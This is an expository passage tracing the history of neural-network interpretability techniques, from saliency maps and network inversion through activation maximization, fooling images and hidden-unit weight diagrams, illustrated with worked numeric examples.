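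The saliency map shows the highest-scoring voxels as bright shapes inside a box. Slices of an anatomical scan cover the walls of the box, and the shapes cast shadows on these slices to show where in the brain they lie. The largest shape is at the back of the brain, in the visual cortex.

The second experiment also used 64 scans of eight people, who rested during half of the scans and did a finger movement task during the other half. The network classified each scan as rest or movement, and the map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex, which helps control movement.

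Both results are what a neuroscientist would expect, and the eye-movement map agreed with two established methods applied to the same data. This shows that the map can detect a strong task-related signal. It is weaker evidence that the map shows how the network combines the voxels, because a map could produce these results just by showing where activity follows the task.

The eye-movement data also gave the researchers little need for a tool designed for nonlinear networks. A linear network's weights can serve as the map, and Mørch called the difference in error between linear and nonlinear networks essentially insignificant for large training sets. The lowest average errors on held-out scans were 0.0172 for linear networks and 0.0140 for nonlinear ones, and both types improved almost equally as the training set grew. Earlier, in 1996, the group had reported that nonlinear networks predicted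 these scans significantly better.

On three horizontal slices of the brain, Mørch and colleagues found that maps from their first-order and second-order approximations looked almost identical to a map of the directly computed change in error. They then sampled one slice at nine resolutions and trained a new network for each. Both approximations became more accurate as the number of voxels grew, and at the highest resolution the second-order term made almost no difference. This makes sense because each voxel then contributes little to the output, and a first-order estimate is most accurate for small changes.

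However, the directly computed map also kept the weights fixed. So the two checks support using derivatives to estimate the change in error, but they don't test the decision not to retrain.

### Voxels that carry the same information

Mørch warned that correlated inputs, a problem Moody had also noted, can make the saliency map fail completely. If several voxels follow the task perfectly, the map shows nothing.

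For example, suppose two voxels always have the same value, either 1 or −1, and the desired output is also that value. A linear network with a weight of 0.5 on each voxel is always right. If an analyst removes one voxel and retrains, the other voxel's weight rises to 1 and the error stays at zero, so the saliency is zero by the original definition. If the analyst removes the voxel without retraining, the error rises to 0.25. The first-order estimate of this increase is zero because the network had no error before the removal, while the second-order term gives 0.25.

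The data had 34,863 voxels and 64 scans, so a network retrained without one voxel could usually make up for its loss. The original definition would therefore probably have produced a nearly blank map, and the approximation was more useful partly because it left out retraining. By 1998 Mørch was using the saliency map for lack of anything better and advised against interpreting it in detail because of its "debatable value as a visualization tool".

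### From deletion to derivatives

Work on the method continued in Denmark. *Visualization and Analysis of 3D Functional Brain Images* (1996), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Denmark, applied saliency maps to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), another way to record brain activity. In 2002 Ulrik Kjems, a co-author of the 1995 paper, and colleagues introduced a sensitivity map that uses derivatives instead of deletion. For each voxel, they squared the derivative of the logarithm of the model's probability for the correct class, then averaged over the scans in each class and then over the classes. Others used this technique to detect skin cancer from the light that skin scatters. In *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps* (2011), Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues extended it to support vector machines and similar models.

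Squared derivatives do not show whether more activity in a voxel makes a class more or less likely. Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues looked for a way to keep the sign in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging* (2012). They scanned six people who saw a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, the right half, both halves or neither. In one test, the classifier had to separate "left or right" from "both or neither". More activity in the brain region that responds to the left half is evidence for "left or right" if the region for the right half is quiet, and evidence against it if that region is active. Positive and negative derivatives can therefore cancel when averaged, as they did for rainfall in the crop network.

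They solved this by grouping scans with similar activity and similar derivatives, then averaging the derivatives within each group. This gives a few signed maps, whereas the explanation vectors of Baehrens and colleagues give one for every case. Rasmussen and colleagues also point to a 2005 method by Polina Golland and colleagues that explained support vector machines near individual examples in studies of anatomical shape differences. Baehrens and colleagues therefore had a close precedent for explaining single cases, although their own method covered many more kinds of classifier.

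Rasmussen and colleagues traced their sensitivity analysis to Zurada's work of 1994 and 1997, so this branch of neuroimaging drew directly on the methods of the 1990s. It also had some contact with deep learning, since *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) cites both the signed maps and the saliency maps of 2013. Gotsopoulos et al. later compared several ways of scoring voxels in neural networks trained on fMRI scans, including tests on simulated data where they knew which voxels carried the signal.

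### The 1995 and 2013 maps compared

The 1995 map describes a trained network as a whole, while Simonyan and colleagues made a separate map for each photograph. One map for all the scans is reasonable because preparing such data, as Mørch describes it, includes fitting each person's scans to a standard brain. A given voxel then refers to roughly the same place in everyone, whereas photographs have no such common layout.

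The earlier map also measures a change in error, so it requires the correct answer for every scan. The later one needs only the score for a class, so an analyst can make maps for "dog" and "cat" from the same photograph, even if it contains no cat.

The 1995 score also estimates the effect of deleting an input, while the 2013 score is a derivative. The first-order estimate of the 1995 score therefore contains x_ni ∂y_n/∂x_ni, where the 2013 score has only ∂y_n/∂x_ni. Converting the 1995 map into the 2013 map would require keeping the term for a single image, dropping the remaining error and the input value, and reducing the result to one absolute value per pixel.

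None of these steps needs new mathematics, and the number of scores is similar, with 34,863 voxels in the eye-movement map and 50,176 pixels in an image of AlexNet's size. The larger change is in purpose. Mørch and colleagues used the network to learn which parts of the brain take part in a task, so a map for one scan would have been of limited use to them. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to know which pixels in one photograph supported one class, which the 1995 map cannot show.

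### Where the 2013 authors could have met the term

Researchers who study visual attention had used the term "saliency map" for a decade before the brain-scan paper. In 1985 Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed a model of how the brain decides where to look next. Itti and Koch (2001) describe the model as centred on a two-dimensional map of how conspicuous each location in the visual field is. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, turned the idea into a program that combines image features at several scales into one map, then visits locations in order of decreasing saliency. This kind of map depends only on the image, so it does not explain how a trained classifier responds to the image or relate to any particular class.

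Neural network researchers were using both meanings of "saliency map" in 1995. At that year's NIPS conference, Niebur and Koch's *Control of Selective Visual Attention* presented an attention model based on a saliency map.

Computer vision researchers also used "saliency" to describe parts of an image that are useful for matching or recognition. *An Affine Invariant Salient Region Detector* (Kadir, Zisserman and Brady, 2004) calls a region salient if both its contents and its scale are unpredictable. The online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* now uses "saliency map" for any display of how much each pixel contributed to a classification, and lists "sensitivity map" as another name.

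| Source | What gets a score | What saliency means |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and Ullman, 1985 | A location in the visual field | How conspicuous it is |
| Le Cun and colleagues, 1990 | A weight | The estimated rise in training error if it is deleted |
| Ruck, 1990 | An input variable | The sum of the absolute derivatives of the outputs |
| Mørch and colleagues, 1995 | A voxel | The rise in training error if it is removed |
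| Kadir and colleagues, 2004 | A region of an image | How unpredictable its contents and scale are |
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | A pixel | The largest absolute derivative of a class score over the three colours |

Andrew Zisserman co-wrote both the 2004 and 2013 papers, so he had been using the word for years. Simonyan and colleagues don't say where they took it from. Their 13 references don't include the brain-scan paper, Optimal Brain Damage, or any work on visual attention. Vision research is still the most likely source, because "saliency map" was a familiar term there. Their full name for the method, "image-specific class saliency map", would also make sense to readers who knew saliency maps as pictures of what stands out in an image, whatever its class.

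## Optimizing an input: network inversion and activation maximization

Saliency maps use the input gradient once, to score the parts of an existing photograph or brain scan. An analyst can also use the gradient to create a new input, by repeatedly changing the input and recomputing the gradient until the network gives a chosen response. In the late 1980s researchers used this method, which they called network inversion, to find an input that produces a chosen output. After 2009 researchers used a closely related method, activation maximization, to find the input that most strongly activates one unit.

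### Running a network backward

To invert a network, the analyst keeps the weights fixed and chooses a target output and a starting input. A forward pass computes the actual output, and a backward pass computes how the error changes with each input value. The analyst then moves each input value a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps until the output is close enough to the target.

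The lender's network gives an output y of 0.724 for the applicant with an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.5. If the target is 0.8, the squared error is E = ½(y − 0.8)², and each step changes input x_i by η(0.8 − y) ∂y/∂x_i, where η is the step size. With η = 10, the first step raises income by 10 × 0.076 × 0.207 = 0.16 and lowers debt by 10 × 0.076 × 0.257 = 0.20.

| Stage | Income | Debt | Output |
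|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.724 |
| After one step | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.791 |
| After two steps | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.794 |
| End of the search | 1.19 | 0.26 | 0.800 |

A search that starts from an income of 2 and a debt of 1 ends at an income of about 2.07 and a debt of about 0.90 instead. Both answers are correct, because the network outputs 0.8 for every applicant along a curve, and each search stops where it reaches that curve.

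The search could never reach a target of 0.9. Hidden unit A cannot exceed 1 and hidden unit B cannot fall below 0, so the output unit's total stays below 2 and its output below 0.881. The search would keep raising income and lowering debt, even after debt fell below zero.

### A network that learned to spell

The earliest publication on inversion known to later researchers in the field is Ronald Williams's *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (1986). Williams, who also co-authored the 1986 backpropagation paper, pointed out that any one of a network's inputs, weights and outputs can be computed from the other two. A forward pass finds the output, training finds the weights, and inversion finds the input.

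Williams tried this on a drastically simplified version of the NETtalk pronunciation network. It took three letters at a time as input and gave the sound of the middle one. It learned the seven words can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. To run it backward and spell a word from its sounds, Williams set every unknown letter unit to 0.1, ran about 50 cycles with a step size of 0.1, and took the most active letter in each position as the answer.

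In the training data, "car" and "con" have the same vowel sound. Given that sound, the network filled the gap between c and r with "a" and the gap between c and n with "o". In other tests, Williams presented a word one sound at a time. "Was" and "won" also share a vowel sound, so the vowel's spelling is ambiguous until the last consonant. After the second sound of "was", the best spelling was "wos". After the final sound, the vowel changed to "a", which was possible because it was still inside the three-letter window. Williams reported that the vowel was correct in every such test once the last sound was available.

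A test on seven words shows that the procedure works, but Williams left open how well it would do on a large network. Williams also noted that inversion, like training, usually has many solutions, so the analyst needs another requirement, such as that the solution stay close to the starting point.

### Many inputs for one output

According to later accounts, Linden and Kindermann (1989) arrived at the same algorithm independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. They observed that the solution is not unique and depends on where the search starts. They recommended using inversion to examine networks, including to detect features and test reliability. Interpretability researchers now want similar things from such methods.

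Alexander Linden gave a short history of the subject in a newsgroup discussion, *Re: Network Inversion* (1992). It lists experiments from 1988 and 1989 with handwritten digits, part of work on what Linden and Kindermann called minimal microfeatures. It also lists uses other than explanation. For example, Thrun, Möller and Linden trained a network to predict the result of an action, then inverted it to find the action that would bring a system closest to its goal. They used this method to track a target and to balance a pole on a cart.

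Matrix algebra shows why so many inputs can share an output. Rossen's *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* (1990) replaces the step-by-step search with a formula for networks with one hidden layer. The formula undoes each operation in reverse order, using the inverse of the S-shaped function and a pseudo-inverse of each weight matrix, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. A weight matrix often has a null space, a set of changes to the input that leave every hidden unit's total unchanged. Adding any of these changes to one solution gives another. A network with 256 pixels and 30 hidden units has at least 226 independent changes of this kind, so a picture can change a great deal without affecting the output. Linden objected that Rossen had left out the units' biases.

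By 1995, SNNS, a neural network simulator from the University of Stuttgart, included inversion as a built-in feature. A page of its manual, *The Algorithm* (1995), describes the same cycle of forward and backward passes. The search starts with all input units at the same level, which the user can set. The user also chooses the step size and how close the output must come to the target before the search stops.

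### Inversions as test cases

Linden and Kindermann also used inversion to generate counterexamples, inputs that a network gets wrong. These lie very near the boundary between two classes. For instance, if the network has a single logistic output, inverting it with a target of 0.5 gives an input on the boundary. A person can then label this input correctly, add it to the training set and retrain the network, which moves the boundary. In 1990 J. N. Hwang and colleagues used inversion this way for query learning, in which the trained network helps determine which new examples a person should label.

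To get an inversion close to a particular input x₀, Linden and Kindermann added a penalty for distance. In outline, they minimized

E(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²

where λ sets how heavily distance counts. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, objected that this never gives the target output exactly, unless x₀ already does. They are right, since the search settles for a compromise between the two terms, though that matters little to someone who only needs an input near x₀ with roughly the right output. Their own method treats the target output as a strict condition. It then finds the input that meets the condition and is nearest to x₀, or has the smallest or largest value for some chosen inputs.

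They applied it to a network for reading handwritten postcodes, with 256 pixels, 30 hidden units and four outputs that encode the digit. The network recognized 78.1% of the digits in the standard test set. For each of ten digits, they took the network's output and found images that gave the same output while making one of 15 regions as dark or as light as possible. None of the 300 images looked like a digit to a person, but the network classified them all as digits. The method required that classification, and pushing a region to its extreme favours strange images. Still, the result shows that such images exist and that a test on ordinary digits would never reveal them.

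They found a similar result with Fisher's iris measurements. A network that correctly classified every setosa flower in an ordinary test also classified 240 inputs produced by inversion as setosa, although each had at least one measurement near zero, which no real flower could have.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize which points in a plane lie inside a triangle, then retrained it on its own inversions. They started with 40 random examples and added 56 correctly labeled inversions over four rounds. The final boundary followed the triangle much more closely than the boundary of a network trained on 200 random points. The low dimension helped, because 56 points can cover most of a boundary in a plane but not in the space of 256-pixel images.

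### Maximizing the response of a hidden unit

To see what a unit in the first layer responds to, researchers could simply display its weights as an image. For a unit in a higher layer, Erhan and colleagues proposed to search for

x* = the input x with ‖x‖ = ρ that maximizes h(x)

Here h(x) is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, before the S-shaped function, and ‖x‖ is the length of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Without the limit on length, a first-layer unit would have no maximum, because doubling the input doubles the weighted sum. With the limit, the input that maximizes h(x) for a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights. Hidden unit A in the lender's network has weights of 2 and −2, so among inputs of length 1 it responds most to an income of 0.71 and a debt of −0.71. A negative debt makes no sense for an applicant, and in general a limit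 on length does little to keep the input realistic.

They tested the method, which they believed to be new, on two kinds of network with three hidden layers. The networks were trained without labels, either on 2.5 million distorted images of handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) or on 100,000 patches of natural images (12 × 12 pixels). Each search started from random pixel values, and after every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset's images. When they also tried to keep the pixel values of digits within the normal range, the results got worse.

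For each unit, they ran nine searches from different random starts and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer unit's response could easily have had many peaks. They then tested each unit's best image on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. Some third-layer units trained on digits responded most strongly to shapes that resembled digits, and some units trained on natural images to gratings or corners.

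This agreement between starting points is compatible with what Linden and Kindermann reported, because the two searches have different goals. A whole surface of inputs usually meets a target value, as in the lender's network, while the highest value under a length limit usually occurs at isolated points. There may still be more than one such point. When Erhan and colleagues moved from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 patches, the searches no longer converged on a single image. They suspected that the method had worked on the smaller patches because those images were simple, and doubted that a unit trained on large images would have a simple description.

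### When the two methods take the same path

Consider a network with one logistic output y and a target of 1. The squared error is E = ½(1 − y)², and the direction that reduces it fastest is

−∂E/∂x = (1 − y) ∂y/∂x

Activation maximization of the same output moves the input along ∂y/∂x. Since y is always below 1, the factor 1 − y is positive, so the two methods move the input in the same direction and differ only in step length. The same is true of maximizing the output unit's total, z, as Erhan and colleagues did for hidden units, because ∂y/∂x = y(1 − y) ∂z/∂x. The three directions for the lender's first applicant are as follows.

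| Quantity that guides the search | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the output unit's total | 1.036 | −1.286 |
| Raise the output | 0.207 | −0.257 |
| Lower the squared error, target 1 | 0.057 | −0.071 |

Before rounding, the number for debt in every row is −1.24 times the number for income. With small enough steps, all three searches would follow the same path from the same starting point.

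The step lengths still matter in practice. At an output of 0.99, the factor (1 − y) × y(1 − y) is about 0.0001, so inversion has almost stopped, while a search that raises z has not slowed down. Inversion therefore stops on its own when the output is good enough, but activation maximization may continue forever without a constraint such as a length limit.

With several outputs, the paths usually separate. If output k has the target d_k, inversion moves the input along

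Σ_k (d_k − y_k) ∂y_k/∂x

Suppose the output for "dog" is 0.6 with a target of 1, and the output for "cat" is 0.7 with a target of 0. Brightening a certain pixel raises the first output at a rate of 0.3 and the second at a rate of 0.2. Activation maximization for "dog" brightens the pixel, but inversion, which reduces the total squared error across both outputs, darkens it slightly because 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.02.

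Choosing a hidden unit instead of an output doesn't change the mathematics, because the analyst can ignore all the layers above the unit and treat it as the output of a smaller network. Erhan and colleagues mainly added the length limit, the comparison of starting points, and a systematic look at units in each layer of a deep network.

### Class images

Simonyan and colleagues also applied activation maximization to the network behind their saliency maps. Because it had learned from labelled photographs, they knew which output stood for which class. For a class c, they searched for the image I that maximizes

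S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the class score. As in Zeiler and Fergus's network, an input of zero stood for the average training photograph. The penalty is therefore the squared distance from the average photograph, and has the same form as the one Linden and Kindermann used, with the average photograph as x₀. The search started from zero, and they added the average back to the result.

They again used the score rather than the probability, because a search can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of all the other classes. This is the same choice between one target and several as before, since the probability depends on every class's score. When they tried the probability, the images were less clear. The class images often combined different aspects of an object in one picture.

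### Image priors

The images that come out of such searches rarely look like photographs. An image prior is a term or a step that favours images with properties that photographs tend to have. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used priors to find out how much of a photograph each layer of a network preserves. They recorded a layer's activations Φ₀ for a photograph, started from random noise and searched for an image x whose activations Φ(x) matched, by minimizing

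‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term is inversion with a separate target for every unit in a layer. The second, R(x), is the prior. One part of it keeps pixel values from becoming extreme, and the other, called total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. This discourages speckle. In a row of four pixels, the squared differences add up to 3 for the values 0, 1, 0, 1 but only 1 for 0, 0, 1, 1. Squaring the differences also blurs sharp edges, because a smooth ramp of 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 gives a penalty of only ⅓. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that their images looked somewhat washed out as a result. Adding up the differences without squaring them kept the edges but left isolated spikes.

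Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each layer of a network much like AlexNet for 100 photographs. The activations of a reconstruction rarely differed from those of the original by more than 20% of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. Several layers preserved the image with photographic accuracy. The 1,000 class scores alone yielded five different reconstructions of one photograph, and the network responded to all five in practically the same way. Williams, as well as Linden and Kindermann, had noticed that solutions are not unique. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the multiple solutions to learn which differences between images have little effect on a layer's activations.

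In a later paper they showed how closely inversion and activation maximization are related. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used one objective with the same priors for both, and changed only the term that measures success. Expanding the squared distance makes the relationship clear:

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² = ‖Φ(x)‖² − 2 Φ(x)·Φ₀ + ‖Φ₀‖²

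The last part is constant. Activation maximization keeps only the middle part, which is proportional to one unit's activation if Φ₀ is 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest. Inversion also keeps the first part, which penalizes activity in every unit and so suppresses units that should be inactive.

The same objective underlies DeepDream, or "inceptionism", which Google researchers made famous in 2015. It starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever patterns the network already detects in it, so faint resemblances become obvious. Randomly shifting the image between steps, a technique called jitter, made the results sharper.

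Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, altered the image directly after each gradient step instead of using penalties. They shrank all the pixel values, blurred the image, or set to zero the pixels that were faintest or contributed least to the unit's activation. They estimated a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient, as in the 1995 brain-scan score. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave recognizable images in different styles. They wrote that a person could guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case.

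These pictures clearly improve on the 2013 class images, but people chose the settings because they made the pictures look good. The blurring may have produced the smoothness, and the clipping may have produced the plain background around a single object. Showing four styles side by side helps a little, since a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to come from any one setting.

Yosinski and colleagues also tentatively explained why searches without priors fill images with fine, regular texture. In the first layer of their networks, filters for coarse patterns had an average activation of 90, and filters for fine patterns only 5.4. The next layer probably needs larger weights on the fine-pattern filters to use both. The gradient passes back through those weights, so it is larger for fine patterns, and each step adds too much fine texture to the image.

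### Counterexamples, fooling images and adversarial examples

Between 2013 and 2015, researchers found that deep networks confidently misclassify images that people would never confuse. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which requires no gradient. It makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those with the highest confidence for each class. They also used gradient ascent.

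On a digit network, every run took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that looked like static but were classified with at least 99.99% confidence. Static was less successful on AlexNet, where median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although it reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Images made of regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Some also fooled a second network with a different design.

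Nguyen and colleagues recount that a year earlier, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had altered correctly classified photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the network classified them differently. These altered photographs became known as adversarial examples.

| Kind of input | What the network does | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples, 1989 | Gives the wrong class, close to a boundary | A case that a person can label |
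| Postcode inversions, 1999 | Gives the output of a real digit | No recognizable digit |
| Adversarial examples, 2013 | Changes its answer after a tiny alteration | The original photograph |
| Fooling images, 2014 | Names an object with high confidence | Static or a pattern |

The fooling images most resemble the postcode inversions of 1999, since both are unrecognizable inputs that a network treats as familiar. The counterexamples of 1989 are different because they were meant to be useful for training, and a person cannot label static with a correct digit. They are more like adversarial examples, which are found by searching for a small change to an input that produces a chosen wrong answer. Linden and Kindermann's distance penalty served the same kind of search, for an input near x₀ with a chosen output.

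Still, nobody could have inferred from the 1989 method that the change might be invisible. Researchers discovered this in large image networks, and the number of inputs is probably much of the reason. Yosinski and colleagues cite a 2014 explanation by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If the score's derivative with respect to each input is 0.01 in size, changing every input by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 0.0006 with six inputs and by about 15 with AlexNet's 150,528.

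Retraining also worked less well than it had with two-dimensional inputs. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images to the digit network and retrained it. It then recognized the old fooling images, but the evolutionary algorithm soon found others, even after many rounds of retraining. The digit images have 784 pixels, which leaves far more room for new fooling images than two dimensions do.

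Nguyen and colleagues suggested that networks learn the parts of an object and not its overall structure, because many fooling images repeated one element and removing some copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. Yosinski and colleagues, a group that included all three researchers from the earlier study, soon proposed that networks may learn some overall structure too. With better priors, their searches produced images of beetles whose structure extended over more than 100 pixels. Those priors only affect single pixels or close neighbours, so the long-range structure must have come from the network. Both findings can be true if a network has learned something about overall structure but doesn't require it.

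### Feature visualization in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually use the term "feature visualization" for activation maximization with priors, and have applied it to new targets. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. The search starts from noise, penalizes large pixel values and total variation, and randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image at each step. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximizes the summed activation of several neurons that contributed to a prediction, to produce an image of the concept they encode together.

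*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses a deep network to predict how voxels in brain scans of the human visual cortex respond to images, then searches for the image with the strongest predicted response in one voxel or region.

Critics of activation maximization mostly object that its images look unrealistic. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that priors against fine texture also remove real details such as edges, and that earlier methods gave poor images for networks newer than VGG. It recommends MACO, which *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations* also uses. MACO represents the image as a sum of waves of fixed strength. The search can only shift the waves, so it cannot add extra fine texture. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) also object to artifacts and repeated patterns, and they guide the search with feature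 statistics from real images.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single best image is the wrong thing to look for. They ask instead how a feature changes the distribution of natural images. If p(x) is the probability density of an image and s(x) is the feature's activation, they draw images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

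where β sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Suppose there are only three images, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations of 0, 2 and 5. With β = 1, the new probabilities are 0.29, 0.22 and 0.49. Activation maximization would show only the third image. Sampling only from images with activations above 1 would show the second image 90% of the time, though it activates the feature much less than the third.

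The peak of q is the image that maximizes s(x) + (1/β) log p(x). If p is a Gaussian centred on the average photograph, this expression is the class score minus a penalty on squared distance from that average, which is the objective Simonyan and colleagues used for their 2013 class images. But the peak of a distribution can be unlike typical samples from it. If pixels varied independently around grey, the most probable image would be plain grey, and hardly any sample would resemble it.

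Zhou and colleagues drew their samples with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, and tested the method on the vision model DINOv3. The samples look natural partly because the diffusion model has learned what photographs look like. This makes them useful for studying how a feature behaves on photographs. But if the feature also responds strongly to static, as the outputs in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments did, these samples are unlikely to show it.

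## Pictures of what hidden units respond to

Activation maximization searches for an artificial input that strongly activates a hidden unit. Researchers in both periods also pictured hidden units without a search, using either a unit's weights or the real inputs that activated it most. The question of what hidden units had learned was new in the 1980s. Hinton (1989) explained that earlier learning procedures could only associate representations that someone had specified from outside. A network trained by backpropagation develops its own representations, and researchers wanted to see them. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1989) discussed the question in *What's hidden in the hidden units?*, an article in the computer magazine BYTE.

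### Drawing the weights

A hidden unit that receives the input directly has one weight for each input value, so an analyst can lay out the weights in the same arrangement as the inputs. The usual picture is a Hinton diagram, which shows each weight as a square. The square's size shows the weight's magnitude, and its color is white for a positive weight and black for a negative one.

A unit's receptive field is the set of inputs that activate it. In a chapter of *Perspectives in Memory Research*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988) borrowed the term from the study of sensory neurons. For a unit connected directly to the input, a picture of the weights also shows the input it responds to most strongly.

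Rumelhart and colleagues printed such a diagram for their family tree network, in which the 24 inputs for people fed six hidden units. They drew the weights for the 12 English people in one row and those for their Italian counterparts underneath. One unit mainly separated the two nationalities, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of this was explicit in the input, which had a separate unit for each person, so any two people were equally different.

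### Detecting a rising tone

In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) used weight diagrams to explain how a network detects a faint pattern in noise. The network's 54 inputs formed an artificial spectrogram, a grid of the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments. Each spectrogram contained one tone, which either stayed level or rose through two bands at the start before levelling off. The tone could begin at any of five times. The network had 24 hidden units and two outputs, one for "rising" and one for "level".

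Inputs on the tone had a value of 0.4 and the rest 0.1, plus random noise large enough to hide many of the rises. When Plaut and Hinton trained the network on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, it relied on chance patterns in the noise and did badly on new examples. So they generated a new example every time, 250,000 in all. The final network was right 97.8% of the time, which they considered close to the best possible, since noise can make a rising tone look exactly like a level one.

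They also shrank every weight slightly at each update, partly to make the pictures easier to read. Once training settles, this shrinkage balances the error gradient, so w = −k ∂E/∂w, with the same constant k for every weight. A large square then marks a weight that strongly affects the error. Mozer and Smolensky's gate estimate, applied to a single connection, is −w ∂E/∂w, which here equals w²/k, so it also ranks the weights by magnitude.

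In the diagrams, the units that favoured "rising" had large weights mainly where the two kinds of tone differ. Together they covered every frequency and starting time. Each unit responded to several versions of the rise, and several units responded to each version. Plaut and Hinton called this an "ecology", in which each filter fills a niche that the others leave. They concluded that such a set of filters would be very hard to design by analysis, because the best value of each weight depends on all the others.

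The evidence for this account is mostly the pictures, which the researchers interpreted by eye. It is still convincing because they had made the data and knew exactly which inputs held the useful information. Someone looking at the weights of a network trained on real speech would not have that knowledge to check their interpretation against.

Their other network was harder to interpret. It used 18 hidden units to estimate the angle of a single straight edge in a 15 by 15 pixel image, and the edge's distance from the centre. Many of the hidden units resembled cells in the retina that respond to a bright centre with a dark surround, or the reverse. They did not look like edge detectors, even though the network performed the task almost perfectly. Each edge activated many hidden units, each of which also helped to detect many other edges.

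### Sonar echoes

Gorman and Sejnowski's 1988 study, *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, applied this kind of analysis to real measurements. The network classified sonar echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or a similarly shaped rock. According to *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes that accompany the data, the set contained 208 echoes, each described by the energy in 60 frequency bands. The sonar pulse rose in pitch, so the higher bands also came later. A plot of a hidden unit's 60 weights therefore shows which frequencies affect the unit and when.

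| Hidden units | Correct on new echoes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 87.6% |
| 12 | 90.4% |
| 24 | 89.2% |

These figures come from the tests in which the training and test sets both covered the full range of angles. An analyst could study a network with only three hidden units and lose less than three percentage points of accuracy.

Gorman and Sejnowski examined the hidden units' weights together with the echoes that activated them, and identified signal features the units had learned to detect. They judged the network's strategy comparable to that of trained human listeners. The accuracy figures are only weak evidence for this, because two systems can be equally accurate for different reasons. Three listeners scored between 88% and 97%, but they may have used information in the raw sound that was missing from the 60 numbers given to the network.

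### What a unit contributes

An analyst who looks only at a unit's incoming weights can mistake its function. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) gives the example of a network trained to estimate the curvature of a surface from its shading. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski had trained the network for this task, yet they found that many of its hidden units had weights like those of bar and edge detectors in the visual cortex. They argued that a unit's function also depends on its outgoing weights, which they called its projective field.

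A procedure from Plaut and Hinton's paper illustrates the same point. It replaces one hidden unit with ten identical copies and gives each copy a tenth of the original's outgoing weights. The network still computes exactly the same function, but its weight diagrams now show ten detectors instead of one.

Sanger's contribution analysis (1989) takes account of both sides of a hidden unit. The contribution of hidden unit j to output k for one input pattern is

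c_jk = a_j × v_jk

where a_j is the unit's activation and v_jk is its weight to that output. A very active unit with a tiny outgoing weight contributes little, and so does an inactive unit with a large one. The lender's network gives these contributions for two applicants.

| Applicant | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Output unit's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 1.0, debt 0.5 | 0.731 × 2 = 1.462 | 0.500 × −1 = −0.500 | 0.962 |
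| Income 3.0, no debt | 0.998 × 2 = 1.995 | 0.047 × −1 = −0.047 | 1.948 |

B counts against the first applicant and hardly affects the second. The contributions and any bias add up to the output unit's total, so removing a unit changes that total by exactly its contribution. Differentiating this total, instead of the error, with respect to Mozer and Smolensky's gates would give the same product.

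Sanger computed each hidden unit's contribution to each output for every input pattern in a small version of NETtalk, which gives a three-dimensional table. A slice for one output has a row for each pattern and a column for each hidden unit. Principal component analysis of this slice finds groups of hidden units whose contributions rise and fall together. The number of hidden units mainly involved in a component shows whether one unit performs a function alone or many share it. Researchers later used contributions to study networks in which some connections bypass the hidden units, where hidden activations alone describe only part of what the network does.

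### Beyond the first layer

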